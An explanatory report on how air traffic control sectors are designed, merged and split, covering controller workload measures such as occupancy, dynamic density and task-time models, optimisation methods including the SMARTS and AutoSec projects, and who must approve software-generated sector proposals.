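# Human judgement in AI-assisted air traffic sector design

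## How airspace is divided into sectors, and who decides

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance from one another. To make the job manageable, the organisations that provide this service divide controlled airspace into sectors. A sector is a volume of airspace, with sides, a floor and a ceiling, for which one small team of controllers is responsible at a given time. The teams that handle traffic between airports work together in an area control centre and hand each aircraft from one team to the next as it crosses the region.

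Control rooms merge and split sectors during the day as traffic rises and falls, shifts begin and end, and storms block routes. People have long made these choices from experience, with some help from traffic forecasts. Optimisation and machine learning can now generate proposed sector boundaries and opening and closing times. In the schemes closest to operational use, a person must still approve these proposals. How much protection this approval provides depends on who the person is, what they know about the traffic, and how long they have to review the proposal.

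In *Dynamic sectorisation over the West End region of UK airspace*, a study done with the national provider NATS, Yang describes UK airspace as three large flight information regions, which are divided into local areas and then into elementary sectors. An elementary sector is the smallest volume that a team can control as a separate sector. Designers assemble sectors from smaller pieces called airspace blocks. The set of sectors open at one time is a configuration, and an opening schedule is the planned sequence of configurations for a day or a shift. The West End is a small region, but its seven elementary sectors can be grouped in 877 different ways. Many of those groupings would be useless because a sector has to be one connected volume, and Yang's optimiser chose only from a list of valid configurations.

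### The people involved

A sector team usually has two members. The tactical controller, also called the executive controller, talks to pilots and gives the instructions that keep aircraft apart. The British minima are five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The planning controller works further ahead, agreeing with neighbouring teams how each aircraft will enter and leave the sector. FAA's *Part 2. Air Route Traffic Control Centers*, from the US aviation regulator, describes a similar pair, called radar and radar associate. SESAR JU's *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing*, from the EU body that runs the SESAR air traffic research programme, describes a variant in which one planner serves two executive controllers and can shift the boundary between them to even out their work.

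That planner is an exception. The supervisor, who runs the operations room and is responsible for everything in it, ordinarily chooses the configuration, not the controller who separates aircraft. Under SESAR JU's *SESAR Solution PJ09-W2-44 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3*, the operating concept for dynamic sectors in Europe, the supervisor normally delegates the balancing of traffic against capacity to a flow manager, but keeps watch and can overrule. The flow manager compares expected traffic with each sector's capacity, hours ahead, and proposes a remedy, such as opening another sector or restricting flights. The concept also allows the flow manager to be a supervisor. At a centre that works this way, one person may both request a proposal from the software and approve it, without anyone else checking it.

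Airspace designers work much earlier and outside the control room. They create the sectors and configurations that everyone else later chooses from, and SESAR JU wants them to refine these using complexity data and controllers' reports on how usable a sector is. Working controllers also take part in design. NATS says they test early concepts in simulation, contribute to the safety work and later train their colleagues. Many members of its airspace change team are also licensed controllers.

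The designer judges whether a sector shape is workable, the flow manager judges whether the forecast traffic will fit it, and the supervisor decides whether to change over now with the people on shift. A mistake by any of them adds to the sector team's workload, which is the demand that traffic places on a controller. By then the team is busy separating aircraft and has little say in these decisions.

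### Why sectors merge at night and split at peaks

Limits on night flights at London's airports leave British airspace quiet between about 23:30 and 06:00. Elementary sectors then merge into larger ones, a practice known as band-boxing. Merging saves staff, but it is also done for safety. According to *ATM Sector Management*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, opening unneeded sectors can leave controllers working three or four hours without a break, and too little traffic makes people prone to lapses.

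As traffic builds, the supervisor splits the sectors again. Each centre sets its own triggers, typically expected traffic above 90% of a sector's capacity or more than 20 aircraft on the radio frequency at once. A forecast of thunderstorms may also count. Before taking over any aircraft, the new team has to check its equipment, tell the neighbouring sectors, and get a briefing from the existing team on conflicts, pilots' requests and weather. This adds work just when traffic is growing, so supervisors usually open a sector 10 to 20 minutes before the expected rise. They should merge sectors only when they are fairly sure they will not have to reopen them within 30 to 40 minutes.

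Sectors can only be split so far, because every new boundary adds handovers. When an aircraft moves to the next sector, the pilot changes frequency and calls a new controller, who has to answer promptly, and both control teams spend effort on the transfer. In a smaller sector, these transfers take up a larger share of each flight's time there. SKYbrary's rule of thumb is that a sector is inefficient if it has less than about five minutes of flight time, which is 40 nautical miles at 480 knots. The sector-drawing program in *Airspace Sectorisation using Constraint-Based Local Search* (Jägare, Flener and Pearson, 2013) used a much lower minimum of 60 seconds for any single flight's stay, which it could still breach at a penalty.

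Splitting a sector in two therefore need not double the traffic it can handle. *Sectorisation*, another SKYbrary article, explains that the capacities of elementary sectors do not simply add up, so planners calculate a figure for each configuration. Optimisation research sometimes adds capacities anyway. *ASPaeroFlow* (2026) presents a method for planning sector splits and flight changes together. In its worked example, five sectors can each take one aircraft, so splitting one raises the total from five to six. The example is meant to explain the notation, but a real proposal that added capacities this way could easily overstate how much capacity a split adds.

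Staffing also limits how many sectors can be open. Each open sector needs its own team, and controllers can work only the sectors for which they hold a current qualification. FAA centres group sectors into areas of specialisation, and controllers must stay current on the sectors in their own area, so a spare controller from another area may not be qualified to help. Europe is short of controllers too. *New EU report highlights need for greater investment*, from CANSO, the trade association of air navigation providers, describes recruiting and training enough controllers as a huge challenge, even after some growth in numbers. When no qualified team is free, the supervisor cannot split sectors any further. The remaining option is to restrict the number of aircraft entering the sector, which usually causes delay.

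### Three problems under one name

Writers use "sectorisation" for different tasks. Yang uses it for merging and splitting existing elementary sectors, while Jägare and colleagues use it for drawing the sectors in the first place, which they expressly distinguish from configuration. The ambiguity matters for human review because the tasks leave people very different amounts of time to examine the software's output.

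Drawing new sectors is the slowest part of dividing airspace. According to SESAR JU, airspace design takes place from years to six months before the flights concerned. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre took several years to restructure the airspace above the Netherlands and north-west Germany, according to ATC Network's *Optimising airspace above the Netherlands and north west Germany*. There are many chances to reject a bad proposal, because designers can simulate it, controllers can object to it and safety specialists can examine it closely. Formal training of the wider workforce begins only when the design is mature.

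Adjusting existing boundaries is a smaller change in geometry but often a harder one to review. The new layout should stay close to the old, as Jägare and colleagues note, because moving from one to the other has a cost. SESAR JU's concept supplies ready-made parts for the purpose:

- shareable blocks, which attach in a pre-defined way to one neighbouring sector or another;
- smaller modules, which shift a boundary by ten nautical miles or so;
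- slices 1,000 feet thick, which raise or lower a floor or ceiling.

Planning for changes to sector boundaries runs from days to hours ahead, and SESAR JU's *SESAR Solution PJ09-W2.02 Contextual Note* (2023) emphasises the window from six hours to 15 minutes before the traffic arrives. If sectors are built from pre-defined parts, designers and controllers can examine the permitted shapes months earlier, and the decision on the day is which neighbouring sector gets each part. If the software draws the boundaries freely, the reviewer may first see a sector only a few hours before a controller has to work it.

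Scheduling the merging and splitting of approved sectors requires no new boundaries. Planners draft the opening schedule months ahead by comparing forecast demand with each sector's capacity. They start this early partly because the schedule depends on having controllers with the right licences, and they revise it as forecasts and staffing change. On the day, the supervisor works hours and then minutes ahead. SESAR JU describes changes to the plan during operations as rare under present methods, though the planned merging and splitting is routine.

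Familiar options are easier to judge when a supervisor has only ten minutes, but the choice can still be awkward. For example, replacing one upper and two lower sectors with three stacked layers needs no extra team, but for a few minutes some controllers will be handling aircraft well outside their new boundaries. There is also no agreed right answer. Over one week of West End traffic, Yang's two simple algorithms matched the configuration actually in use about 9% and 15% of the time. Crude modelling probably explains much of the mismatch, but Yang also notes that shift supervisors may differ in how they group the sectors, so a proposal isn't wrong just because it departs from past practice.

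### From fixed sectors to dynamic airspace configuration

Sectors were originally designed around fixed routes. The FAA still tells its centres to draw boundaries that contain the longest possible stretches of airway, and many European configurations are built from sectors designed similarly. But Europe has been moving to free route airspace, where operators can plan more direct paths, and SESAR JU expected almost all European airspace to work like this by the end of 2024. Boundaries drawn around the old airways may therefore fit the traffic badly.

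One response is dynamic airspace configuration, which changes sectors, or how they are grouped, to follow expected traffic. SESAR developed its version in project P07.05.04, which aimed to provide automated support for optimising configurations against predicted workload. A later project set out blocks, modules and slices as the options. Its successor combined configuration with flow management, so that a flow manager could use one process to weigh a new sector against delaying flights. The successor planned seven exercises with ten air navigation providers and EUROCONTROL. SESAR JU published the project's summary in March 2023.

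Merging and splitting approved sectors is everyday work, and supervisors already use software to help them do it. SESAR JU's *More efficient airspace management* describes a tool that groups and ungroups sectors to match demand, staffing and weather, and lists 34 places that have implemented it. The ATM Master Plan implementation report for 2022 put the same tool under a European target for managing pre-defined configurations. That target was running two years late, with completion then expected at the end of 2024, so "implemented" probably covers a wide range of actual use.

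Flexible boundaries are further off. SESAR JU's *SDO 3*, in the 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan, still lists finer-grained and more dynamic configurations as something for providers to implement. SESAR JU's *Strategic Deployment Objectives (SDOs) Supporting Material* (2024) links that action to the project summarised in 2023.

Using AI to draw the sectors themselves is still at the research stage. The main European effort described here, SMARTS, ran from September 2023 to February 2026, and *SMARTS*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), classes it as exploratory. CORDIS's *Smart sectors*, the project's progress report on the EU research portal, gives the planned trials a technology readiness level of 2, near the bottom of a nine-step scale. According to the report, the project was motivated by the fact that current tools often depend on operator experience and basic methods.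 Lema-Esposto, De Urrengoechea and colleagues (2025), in *SMARTS solution for airspace design and configuration*, tested the system on 2023 traffic from the Madrid control centre. The system designs airspace blocks, which the project calls basic volumes, assembles them into sectors, and then plans configurations in near real time, so it addresses both the slowest of these problems and one of the fastest.

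Some newer work is further from present practice. *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control* (2026) trains a model that uses 23 traffic features to choose how many rows and columns a rectangular grid of sectors should have. This method is part of a protocol for autonomous airspace.

### Who has to say yes

"Human-in-the-loop" can mean only that someone watches a screen and could intervene. For sector design, a stricter definition is more useful, in which a named person must accept a proposal before it takes effect. Without that acceptance, the current arrangement stays.

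SESAR JU's operating concept comes close to this. The earlier work behind it called for people to analyse and accept whatever the design and configuration process produced, although it did not cover training. Before the day of operation, the provider's flow and capacity unit makes the final decision on the planned configuration. On the day, the supervisor is responsible, in coordination with the flow manager.

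The longer-term ambition is harder to reconcile with the strict meaning. SESAR JU's *Executive Summary* of the Master Plan anticipates near-real-time configuration and a system that is fully automated for certain phases of flight. If sectors ever change that quickly, a supervisor may not have time to accept each change, and people would have to approve in advance the shapes the software may use and the rules for choosing among them.

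## Estimating controller workload

Any proposal to split a sector or move its boundary relies on an estimate of how hard the resulting sectors will be to work. No instrument measures this directly. Radar shows where the aircraft are, but the effort involved depends on what the controller has to do about them, and one controller may find the same traffic harder than another does. Software therefore uses a proxy that it can calculate from flight plans and radar tracks.

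Programs that draw sectors have no standard proxy for controller workload. Flener and Pearson (2012) surveyed these programs in *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* and found that the definition of workload varied strongly between papers. They divide workload into monitoring aircraft, dealing with conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close) and coordinating with neighbouring sectors. Some programs only count the aircraft that enter and leave, and one of the most cited lines of research gives no quantitative definition. A reviewer told that a design "balances workload" therefore still needs to know which quantity it balances.

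### Counting aircraft

The simplest measure is the hourly entry count, the number of flights that enter a sector in an hour. European providers also state their limits this way. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) defines a sector's declared capacity as the number of entries per hour that the provider reports to the European flow management unit to protect the sector from overload.

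An entry count doesn't reflect how long each aircraft stays in a sector. Suppose sectors A and B each receive 30 aircraft an hour, or one every two minutes. If the average stay is 10 minutes in A and 16 minutes in B, then A holds five aircraft on average and B holds eight, so B's controllers have 60% more aircraft to watch.

Occupancy, the number of aircraft in the sector at one moment or in a short interval, reflects this difference and also shows when traffic is bunched. *Hourly Entry Count Versus Occupancy Count Relationship* (Dalichampt and Plusquellec, 2007) examined three months of summer traffic in one European sector. When 38 aircraft entered in an hour, about the sector's hourly capacity, occupancy was most often around 10 but ranged from 1 to 19. An occupancy of 10 occurred in hours with anywhere from 19 to 58 entries.

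The US regulator already uses occupancy for its alerts. *Survey of Methods to Predict Controller Workload* (Roychoudhury, Spirkovska and colleagues, 2018) reports that traffic managers act when a sector is forecast to hold more aircraft in any one minute than its threshold. European supervisors generally see both counts, but SafeTeam, an EU research project on digital assistants, notes in *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025) that neither shows how the flights will interact.

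In a SafeTeam poll, eight controllers rated the complexity of 19 traffic scenarios from 0 to 10. On average, they rated 60 flights with no potential conflicts 3.8 and 60 flights with 30 potential conflicts 9.4. They agreed much more about the second scenario, which they all rated between 8 and 10, than about the first, where ratings ranged from 1 to 7. Across all the scenarios, the published ratings have a correlation of about 0.9 with the number of potential conflicts and only about 0.2 with the number of flights. (SafeTeam's text gives 0.62 for flights, but its table does not support that figure.) The exact correlations depend on the mix of scenarios, which the researchers chose, so they may not hold for real traffic.

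### Weighting the traffic

Traffic complexity is the name for whatever makes a given number of aircraft harder to handle, such as crossing paths, climbs and close neighbours. Dynamic density is a family of measures that add complexity to the count as a weighted sum. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, give the general form:

DD = N + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + CI

Here N is the number of aircraft, each f is a traffic feature, each w is its weight, and CI stands for the controller's intent. The researchers then left intent out, because radar can show that an aircraft turned but not why the controller turned it. Fitting the rest to observations at the Denver control centre gave:

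DD = 0.79N + 2.17H + 0.88A + 1.02M₅ + 1.18M₁₀ + 1.85C₄₀ + 1.85C₇₀

H is the number of aircraft that changed heading by more than 15 degrees within two minutes, and A is the number that changed altitude by more than 750 feet in that time. M₅ is the number of aircraft whose nearest neighbour is up to 5 nautical miles away, and M₁₀ is the number whose nearest neighbour is 5 to 10 nautical miles away. C₄₀ is the number of aircraft in predicted conflicts that are still 25 to 40 miles apart, and C₇₀ is the number in those still 40 to 70 miles apart. In this formula, a turning aircraft scores 2.96, nearly four times as much as one flying straight and level with no other aircraft nearby.

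The fitted formula leaves out conflicts between aircraft already within 25 miles of each other. Laudeman and colleagues dropped this term because its weight was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. But when 65 controllers at Oakland were asked to weight the same features, they gave this one the highest weight, 4.00. The researchers suggest that such conflicts were too rare in the Denver data to get a significant weight. Software that used the formula would still add nothing to the aircraft count for the most urgent conflicts.

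The weights may not suit other airspace either. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) applies a simplified dynamic density to the region around Brest in France, but only to compare schedules, because the weights came from American airspace. SafeTeam's own simpler formula gives 40% of the weight to total traffic, 40% to potential conflicts and 20% to flights that need little attention, with these flights lowering the score.

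### Adding up the seconds

Task-time models measure workload as the share of a controller's time that the traffic takes up. Roychoudhury and colleagues give a general version that Welch and colleagues developed:

G = G_b + τ_tλ_t + τ_rλ_r + τ_cλ_c

Each τ is the average time a task takes, and each λ is how often it arises. The subscripts stand for transit tasks (mainly handovers), recurring tasks such as scanning the screen, and conflicts. G_b is background work, which Welch and colleagues set at 10% of the controller's time, an admittedly arbitrary figure.

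The times can come from observation or from existing provider models. *Dynamic Airspace Sectorization using Controller Task Load* (Gerdes, Temme and Schultz, 2016) allows 28 seconds for a radar controller to take over a cruising aircraft from a sector in the same centre, or 32 if it comes from another centre. Monitoring takes 5 seconds per aircraft every two minutes. A conflict takes 17 seconds to detect and 60 to resolve. The table applies these figures to sectors A and B, and then to A with less orderly traffic, in which ten conflicts arise each hour and 20 aircraft need an instruction to climb or descend. The 10 seconds for each instruction is an assumption for the example.

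| Each hour | Sector A | Sector B | Sector A, crossing and climbing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Mean occupancy | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Taking over aircraft | 840 s | 840 s | 840 s |
| Monitoring | 750 s | 1,200 s | 750 s |
| Conflicts | 0 s | 0 s | 770 s |
| Climb and descent instructions | 0 s | 0 s | 200 s |
| Total | 26.5 min | 34 min | 42.7 min |

Sector B is busier by occupancy. When A's traffic crosses and climbs, A is clearly harder to control than B, even though both of A's counts stay the same. The totals are too low in every column because they exclude background work and handoffs to the next sector.

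The same arithmetic can estimate the work added by the extra handovers that a split creates. Suppose a new boundary cuts B so that every flight spends eight minutes on each side. Each team does half the monitoring but must take over all 30 aircraft, which comes to 24 minutes of work an hour. Each team's load is therefore only about 30% lower than the load before the split.

All workload models set the overload threshold below 60 minutes of tasks per hour. EUROCONTROL's CAPAN, a simulation method for estimating sector capacity, sets it at 70%, or 42 minutes. Other researchers have used 80% or 90%. The remaining time presumably covers thinking, unexpected events and work missing from the task list, so a threshold applies only to the list it was set for.

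CAPAN simulates a day of traffic through a sector several times, randomly varying entry times and aircraft performance, to find the number of flights at which the peak hour reaches the overload threshold. Flynn and colleagues compared its estimates with declared capacities at the Maastricht centre. In 11 of the 12 sectors with both figures, they were within five flights an hour of each other. In the twelfth, CAPAN's estimate was 42 and the provider's declared capacity was 33. The match is encouraging, but it cannot prove the model right because a declared capacity is itself a judgement. EUROCONTROL was still offering CAPAN to its member states in 2025, with working controllers checking the preliminary results.

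An optimiser with the wrong goal can produce bad sectors even when the workload estimate is reasonable. Gerdes and colleagues first set theirs to balance task load between sectors and avoid irregular angles. It balanced the load partly by adding work to the quiet sectors, giving them sharp corners that passing flights briefly crossed, which created extra handovers. The researchers then added total task load and the number of sector crossings to the goal.

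### How well the estimates match controllers

Researchers need other evidence of workload to test a workload measure against. Laudeman and colleagues used visible activity. For 24.5 hours, observers sat behind controllers at Denver and logged radio calls and actions on the radar display. Aircraft count alone explained 33% of the variation in activity, while dynamic density explained 55%, even with every feature weighted equally. The result ranged from 12% in one session to 90% in another, though.

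Careful weighting added little. On data held back from the fitting, the correlation with activity was 0.71 for the fitted weights, 0.67 for equal weights and 0.65 for the controllers' own weights. Observers can miss mental work, so the controllers' lower figure does not show that they misjudge their own work. A controller who silently watches two aircraft pass just outside the minimum distance may be working hard, but an observer has almost nothing to log.

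Asking controllers directly avoids that problem, but their answers also reflect personal differences. In the largest of these studies, *Dynamic Density* (Kopardekar and Magyarits, 2002), 72 controllers and supervisors watched replays of traffic from 36 sectors at four US centres and rated its complexity every two minutes, giving more than 6,400 ratings. A model using aircraft count alone explained about 23% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of 0.479), while one that pooled the features of four rival dynamic density measures explained about 39% (0.624). On separate test traffic, about 77% of the pooled model's valid estimates fell within one point of the rating, on a scale of 1 to 7. The four measures did best at Denver and worst at Cleveland, so the researchers suspected that something important to Cleveland was missing.

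SafeTeam reports a much higher average correlation, 0.90, between its formula and the ratings of eight controllers who watched 21 speeded-up videos of Austrian traffic. But the researchers had picked videos spaced evenly across the formula's range, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They had also designed the formula to reproduce controllers' ratings in earlier polls. The participants worked online and did not control any traffic. For ordinary traffic in an unfamiliar sector, the American figure of about 0.6 is probably the better guide.

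Physiological signals have been less useful so far. Pupils tend to widen and blinks to shorten as a sector fills. The studies of voice that Roychoudhury and colleagues reviewed found only a weak link with stress. These signals can help to check a model, but they can only be measured while a controller is handling traffic, so they are not available for a sector that does not exist yet.

Some parts of a workload estimate rely on expert judgement, such as the choice of overload thresholds. Newer work tries to learn the relationship between traffic and workload instead. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) criticises dynamic density for ignoring human cognitive capacity, and predicts workload levels from how traffic patterns change over time. Other researchers infer workload from records of when supervisors split sectors.

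### Forecasts and their errors

These tests mostly used past traffic, but a planner has to estimate workload from future traffic, and much can change before it arrives. Flights leave late, avoid storms or take shortcuts given by controllers. In a 2014 presentation on airspace capacity, B. Flynn also listed missing or incorrect flight plans and military activity as reasons traffic can differ from the forecast.

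A small timing error can greatly affect forecasts of occupancy and conflicts. If an aircraft due to spend ten minutes in sector A takes off ten minutes late, it will enter the sector when the forecast has it leaving. The occupancy forecast will be wrong for 20 minutes, though the hourly entry count may not change. Conflict forecasts are even more sensitive to timing. At 480 knots an aircraft covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a one-minute error can create or remove a conflict when the required separation is five nautical miles.

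The measures that best describe the controller's work need the most detail about each flight, and that detail is the first thing to become unreliable as planners look further ahead. Dalichampt and Plusquellec concluded from earlier work on sector load that models more sensitive to flight data should use a shorter planning horizon. Several hours ahead, a program can estimate how many conflicts a traffic flow usually produces, but it cannot predict with much confidence which aircraft will be in them.

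Sridhar and colleagues, as summarised by Roychoudhury and colleagues, found that dynamic density forecasts were accurate five minutes ahead. The forecasts were weaker at 20 minutes, partly because the program did not account for aircraft still to depart, but they still tracked controller activity well. Kopardekar and Magyarits tested forecasts up to 120 minutes ahead. Their original formula performed poorly on forecast traffic, and they had to refit it with the planning horizon as an extra term. The refitted formula had a correlation with ratings of 0.633, against 0.411 for forecast aircraft count. The refitted count model gave each forecast aircraft only two-thirds of the weight of an aircraft already present, in effect discounting flights that might not arrive on time.

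One response is to choose features that can be predicted more reliably. Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke, at the US research organisation MITRE, cut 41 candidate measures to 12, partly by asking how well each could be predicted two hours ahead. The European ASTRA project aims to find complex clusters of traffic one hour ahead, according to CORDIS's *AI-enabled tactical FMP hotspot prediction and resolution*. Both horizons are much shorter than six hours, which is how far ahead SESAR JU's window for changing sector boundaries opens.

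Another response is to include the uncertainty in the forecast. Suarez, Garcia-Ovies and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Viability of an Occupancy Count Prediction Model*, began testing a method that does this for occupancy. A supervisor might accept a forecast of eight aircraft if the actual number could reach nine, but open another sector if it could reach fourteen. Better timing would also free some capacity. Irvine (2015), in *Investigating the capacity benefit of airborne speed adjustment*, studied aircraft that adjust their speed in flight to enter sectors closer to the planned time, and linked the steadier occupancy to higher capacity. Some of the margin in today's limits therefore seems to protect against bad forecasts.

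### What controllers know that the measures leave out

Controllers told Histon and colleagues during visits to control facilities that the structure of the airspace makes traffic harder to manage. They mentioned the shape of the sector, where aircraft enter and leave it, agreements with neighbouring units, and noise and military restrictions. The position of a crossing point also matters. If two routes cross in the middle of a sector, the controller has room to turn either aircraft. If they cross just inside the boundary, the controller may have to quickly agree a solution with the neighbouring team.

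Controllers also simplify traffic by thinking in standard flows and known trouble spots, so a formula that ignores this structure can overstate the difficulty of orderly traffic. Understating it is a greater concern in sector design. Researchers have tested most of these measures in existing sectors, which designers and controllers had already made workable. A new boundary could cut through a familiar flow and make it harder to follow while barely changing the score.

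Radar data does not capture all of a controller's work. At Denver, almost every pilot entering a sector in bad weather asked the controller about turbulence ahead. Laudeman and colleagues point out that none of their features captured those calls.

Workload estimates also tend to omit differences between the people on shift. Roychoudhury and colleagues deliberately left staff shortages, faulty equipment and poor teamwork out of their survey to concentrate on what software can measure and predict. Task-time models typically assume average times, but a trainee or a tired controller near the end of a shift may need longer for each task. If every task in the last column of the table took 20% longer, the total would rise from about 43 minutes to 51. The supervisor usually knows who is training and who has had a hard morning, and may be right to reject a split that looks comfortable on the screen.

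## Computing candidate sectors and opening schedules

Software can use workload estimates to compare sector designs, but it still has to find designs worth comparing. Many methods start by turning the map into a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each point represents an airspace block and is labelled with that block's estimated workload. Each line connects two blocks that share a border and is labelled with the number of aircraft that cross that border in an hour. The software then divides the points into groups, and each group becomes a sector.

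### Objectives and constraints

The unknowns are yes-or-no variables. For block i and sector k, xᵢₖ is 1 if the block belongs to the sector and 0 if it does not, and every block must belong to exactly one sector. If wᵢ is the workload of block i, the workload of sector k is:

Lₖ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₖ + hCₖ

Cₖ is the number of aircraft that cross the sector's boundary each hour, and h is the work that one crossing adds. A program's objective can be to equalize the sectors' workloads, keep the largest workload low, or reduce the total number of crossings. These objectives often conflict, so many programs combine several in a weighted sum.

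The designs must also obey rules about geometry. Flener and Pearson collected the rules that different programs use, and Kostitsyna and Mitchell (2013), in *Local Redesigning of Airspace Sectors*, give a similar list. The main ones are:

- Each sector is a single connected volume.
- Its shape is compact and roughly convex, so that a flight does not leave the sector and then come back.
- Each flight stays long enough to justify the handover. Flener and Pearson suggest two minutes as an example, while Kostitsyna and Mitchell's program uses five by default.
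- Points where major flows cross lie well inside a sector.

A program can treat each rule as hard or soft. It discards any design that breaks a hard rule, but only gives a worse score to one that breaks a soft rule. A reviewer needs to know which rules are soft, because a proposal with a very good workload score may still break one.

### A six-block example

Suppose a region has six blocks, with A, B and C in a row above D, E and F. Their workloads are 14, 10 and 8 minutes an hour in the top row, and 6, 12 and 10 in the bottom row. Each hour, 12 aircraft cross between A and B, 10 between B and C, 4 between D and E, and 6 between E and F. Between the rows, 3 cross between A and D, 5 between B and E, and 2 between C and F. Each crossing of a sector boundary adds half a minute of work to each of the two sectors, and no sector may exceed 40 minutes of work an hour.

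The blocks add up to 60 minutes, so one sector is not enough. There are 31 ways to divide six blocks into two groups, and 15 of them leave both groups connected. Six of these 15 keep both sectors within the limit without counting handovers, but only two still do when handovers are included. The table shows these two designs and a third that fails.

| Sectors | Block workload | Crossings between sectors | Workload with handovers |
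|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 32 and 28 min | 10 | 37 and 33 min |
| ABD and CEF | 30 and 30 min | 19 | 39.5 and 39.5 min |
| ADE and BCF | 32 and 28 min | 23 | 43.5 and 39.5 min |

The perfectly balanced design has the higher peak because its boundary cuts the busy flow between B and C. It also creates nine more minutes of work in total. Two more crossings an hour would take both of its sectors over the limit, while the busier sector in the ABC and DEF design could handle six more.

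A program that minimises the difference in workload between sectors will choose ABD and CEF whether or not the estimate includes handovers, because their workloads are equal in both cases. To choose the better design, ABC and DEF, it has to minimise the peak workload or count the crossings separately.

### Why exact solutions get harder

A person can check 31 designs by hand, but fifty blocks can be split into two groups in about 563 trillion ways, and a real region needs more than two sectors. Most of those groupings are disconnected or overloaded, and a good solver can rule out large numbers of them at once. But each added block roughly doubles the number of two-way splits, so the solver has to rule them out more efficiently as blocks are added.

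Kostitsyna and Mitchell point out that if the region is convex and the only aim is to equalise average aircraft counts, a program can simply sweep a line across the map and cut whenever the strip behind the line has its share of the traffic. The resulting sectors may be long strips that controllers would not want to work.

Rules that make sectors usable also make them hard to compute. Kostitsyna and Mitchell imagine a set of airports, each with a different number of aircraft circling inside a zone that no boundary may cross. Drawing two sectors with equal numbers of aircraft then requires dividing the airports' counts into two groups with the same sum, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. No known method is guaranteed to solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Kostitsyna and Mitchell give similar results for rules about the minimum time an aircraft spends in a sector and the angle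 at which traffic flows cross boundaries.

This proof has limited practical relevance, because dividing a list of numbers is hard only when the numbers are very large, and a sector holds perhaps a dozen aircraft. Farrahi and colleagues, whom Kostitsyna and Mitchell cite, gave a proof that does not depend on large numbers. It starts from the problem of dividing a graph into triangles and shows that minimising the maximum aircraft count is NP-hard even without any rules about shape.

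NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a particular region may still be solvable exactly. When it is not, programs use heuristics, which search for a good design but don't guarantee the best one. Kostitsyna and Mitchell's heuristic starts from the existing sectors, finds the one with the worst score, and tries small changes such as moving a corner of the boundary. It stops when no small change helps, even if a larger rearrangement would. They accept this partly because controllers need to know the shape of their sectors and the usual traffic in them, and would have to relearn both if the design were drawn from scratch.

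### Mixed-integer programming in SMARTS

Mixed-integer programming is a standard technique for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with ordinary quantities. The user writes the objective and constraints as formulas, and a general-purpose solver searches for the best solution. The European project SMARTS uses this technique to assemble sectors.

SMARTS first designs airspace blocks, between years and several months before the day of operation. It then assembles the blocks into sectors, any time from months before to as late as six to eight hours before, and finally plans the day's configurations. According to the CORDIS progress report, the block design uses traffic flows that a clustering program found in past flights, and the researchers tested an early version on French airspace.

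Lui, Lulli and colleagues, in *Airspace Sector Design* (2024), describe how SMARTS assembles the sectors. The inputs are the blocks, the workload in each one (measured by occupancy) and the traffic between neighbours. Some blocks can be sectors on their own. Others need at least one partner, and shareable blocks can only join a sector built around another block. The program maximises:

αW + (1 − α)F

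W is the workload of the least busy sector, so raising it evens out the loads. F is the traffic that passes between blocks without leaving a sector, so raising it reduces handovers. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

This formula ranks the designs in the six-block example differently depending on α. At α = 0.5, the ABC and DEF design scores 30 and the perfectly balanced design scores 26.5. The order reverses once α exceeds about 0.82. The handovers affect the score only through F, so the program does not check whether they push a sector over its limit. Both designs happen to pass, but a sector with a block workload of 38 minutes and several busy borders could look acceptable and be overloaded in practice.

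The program also has to keep each sector connected, so it chooses one block as the sector's anchor and sends an imaginary unit of flow from there to every other block in the sector. The flow may travel only through blocks in the same sector, so it could never reach a detached block. To save time, the program rules out in advance placing two blocks in the same sector if every path between them would give that sector too much workload. Numbering the blocks removes duplicate descriptions of the same sector and halves the number of yes-or-no variables.

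Lui and colleagues tested the program on Madrid's airspace above 37,500 feet, which they divided into 50 blocks. They used 52,325 flights from August 2020 and pooled the month's traffic by hour of the day, giving 16 test cases. The solver appears to have taken no more than about four minutes on any of them. They also tested a heuristic that first joins the blocks with the most traffic between them and then moves blocks between sectors to improve the score. It took under a second, and its scores were on average 11% from the best possible.

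Despite its lower scores, the heuristic balanced workloads more evenly in several test cases, although its sectors always had more traffic between them. Lui and colleagues suggest that traffic in both directions inflates F, so α = 0.5 gives more weight to handovers than it seems to. For the 15:00 case, they found reasonable results on both measures with α from about 0.1 to 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for human judgement.

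The tests were simpler than real sector design. Pooling a month of traffic hides differences between days, and the pandemic was still reducing traffic. Lui and colleagues had no suitable workload limit for the pooled data, so they required between 5 and 15 sectors instead. They also left out shareable blocks and treated the airspace as flat. A three-dimensional problem with all of Madrid's blocks would be much larger, so the four-minute figure may not apply to it.

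### Clustering and evolutionary search in AutoSec

AutoSec, a DLR program, can draw sector boundaries without any existing blocks. Gerdes, Temme and Schultz (2018), in *Dynamic airspace sectorisation for flight-centric operations*, tested it on the four Deco sectors of the Maastricht centre, above 30,000 feet, using flights from 12 July 2012. They split the day into four periods and gave the program the outer boundary, the flight tracks and the desired number of sectors.

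AutoSec first looks for clusters in the aircraft positions. It uses fuzzy clustering, in which a position can belong partly to several clusters, because traffic rarely falls into neat groups. It then draws a Voronoi diagram, which assigns every point on the map to the nearest cluster centre and so produces straight-edged cells. It trims these cells to the real outer boundary and uses them as the first set of sectors.

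An evolutionary algorithm then improves the layout. Each candidate is a list of sector corner positions. The program keeps a population of 80 candidates, combines corners from pairs of good ones, and moves some corners at random. A run of 1,000 generations produces up to 80,000 candidates, and Gerdes and colleagues made ten runs for each layout.

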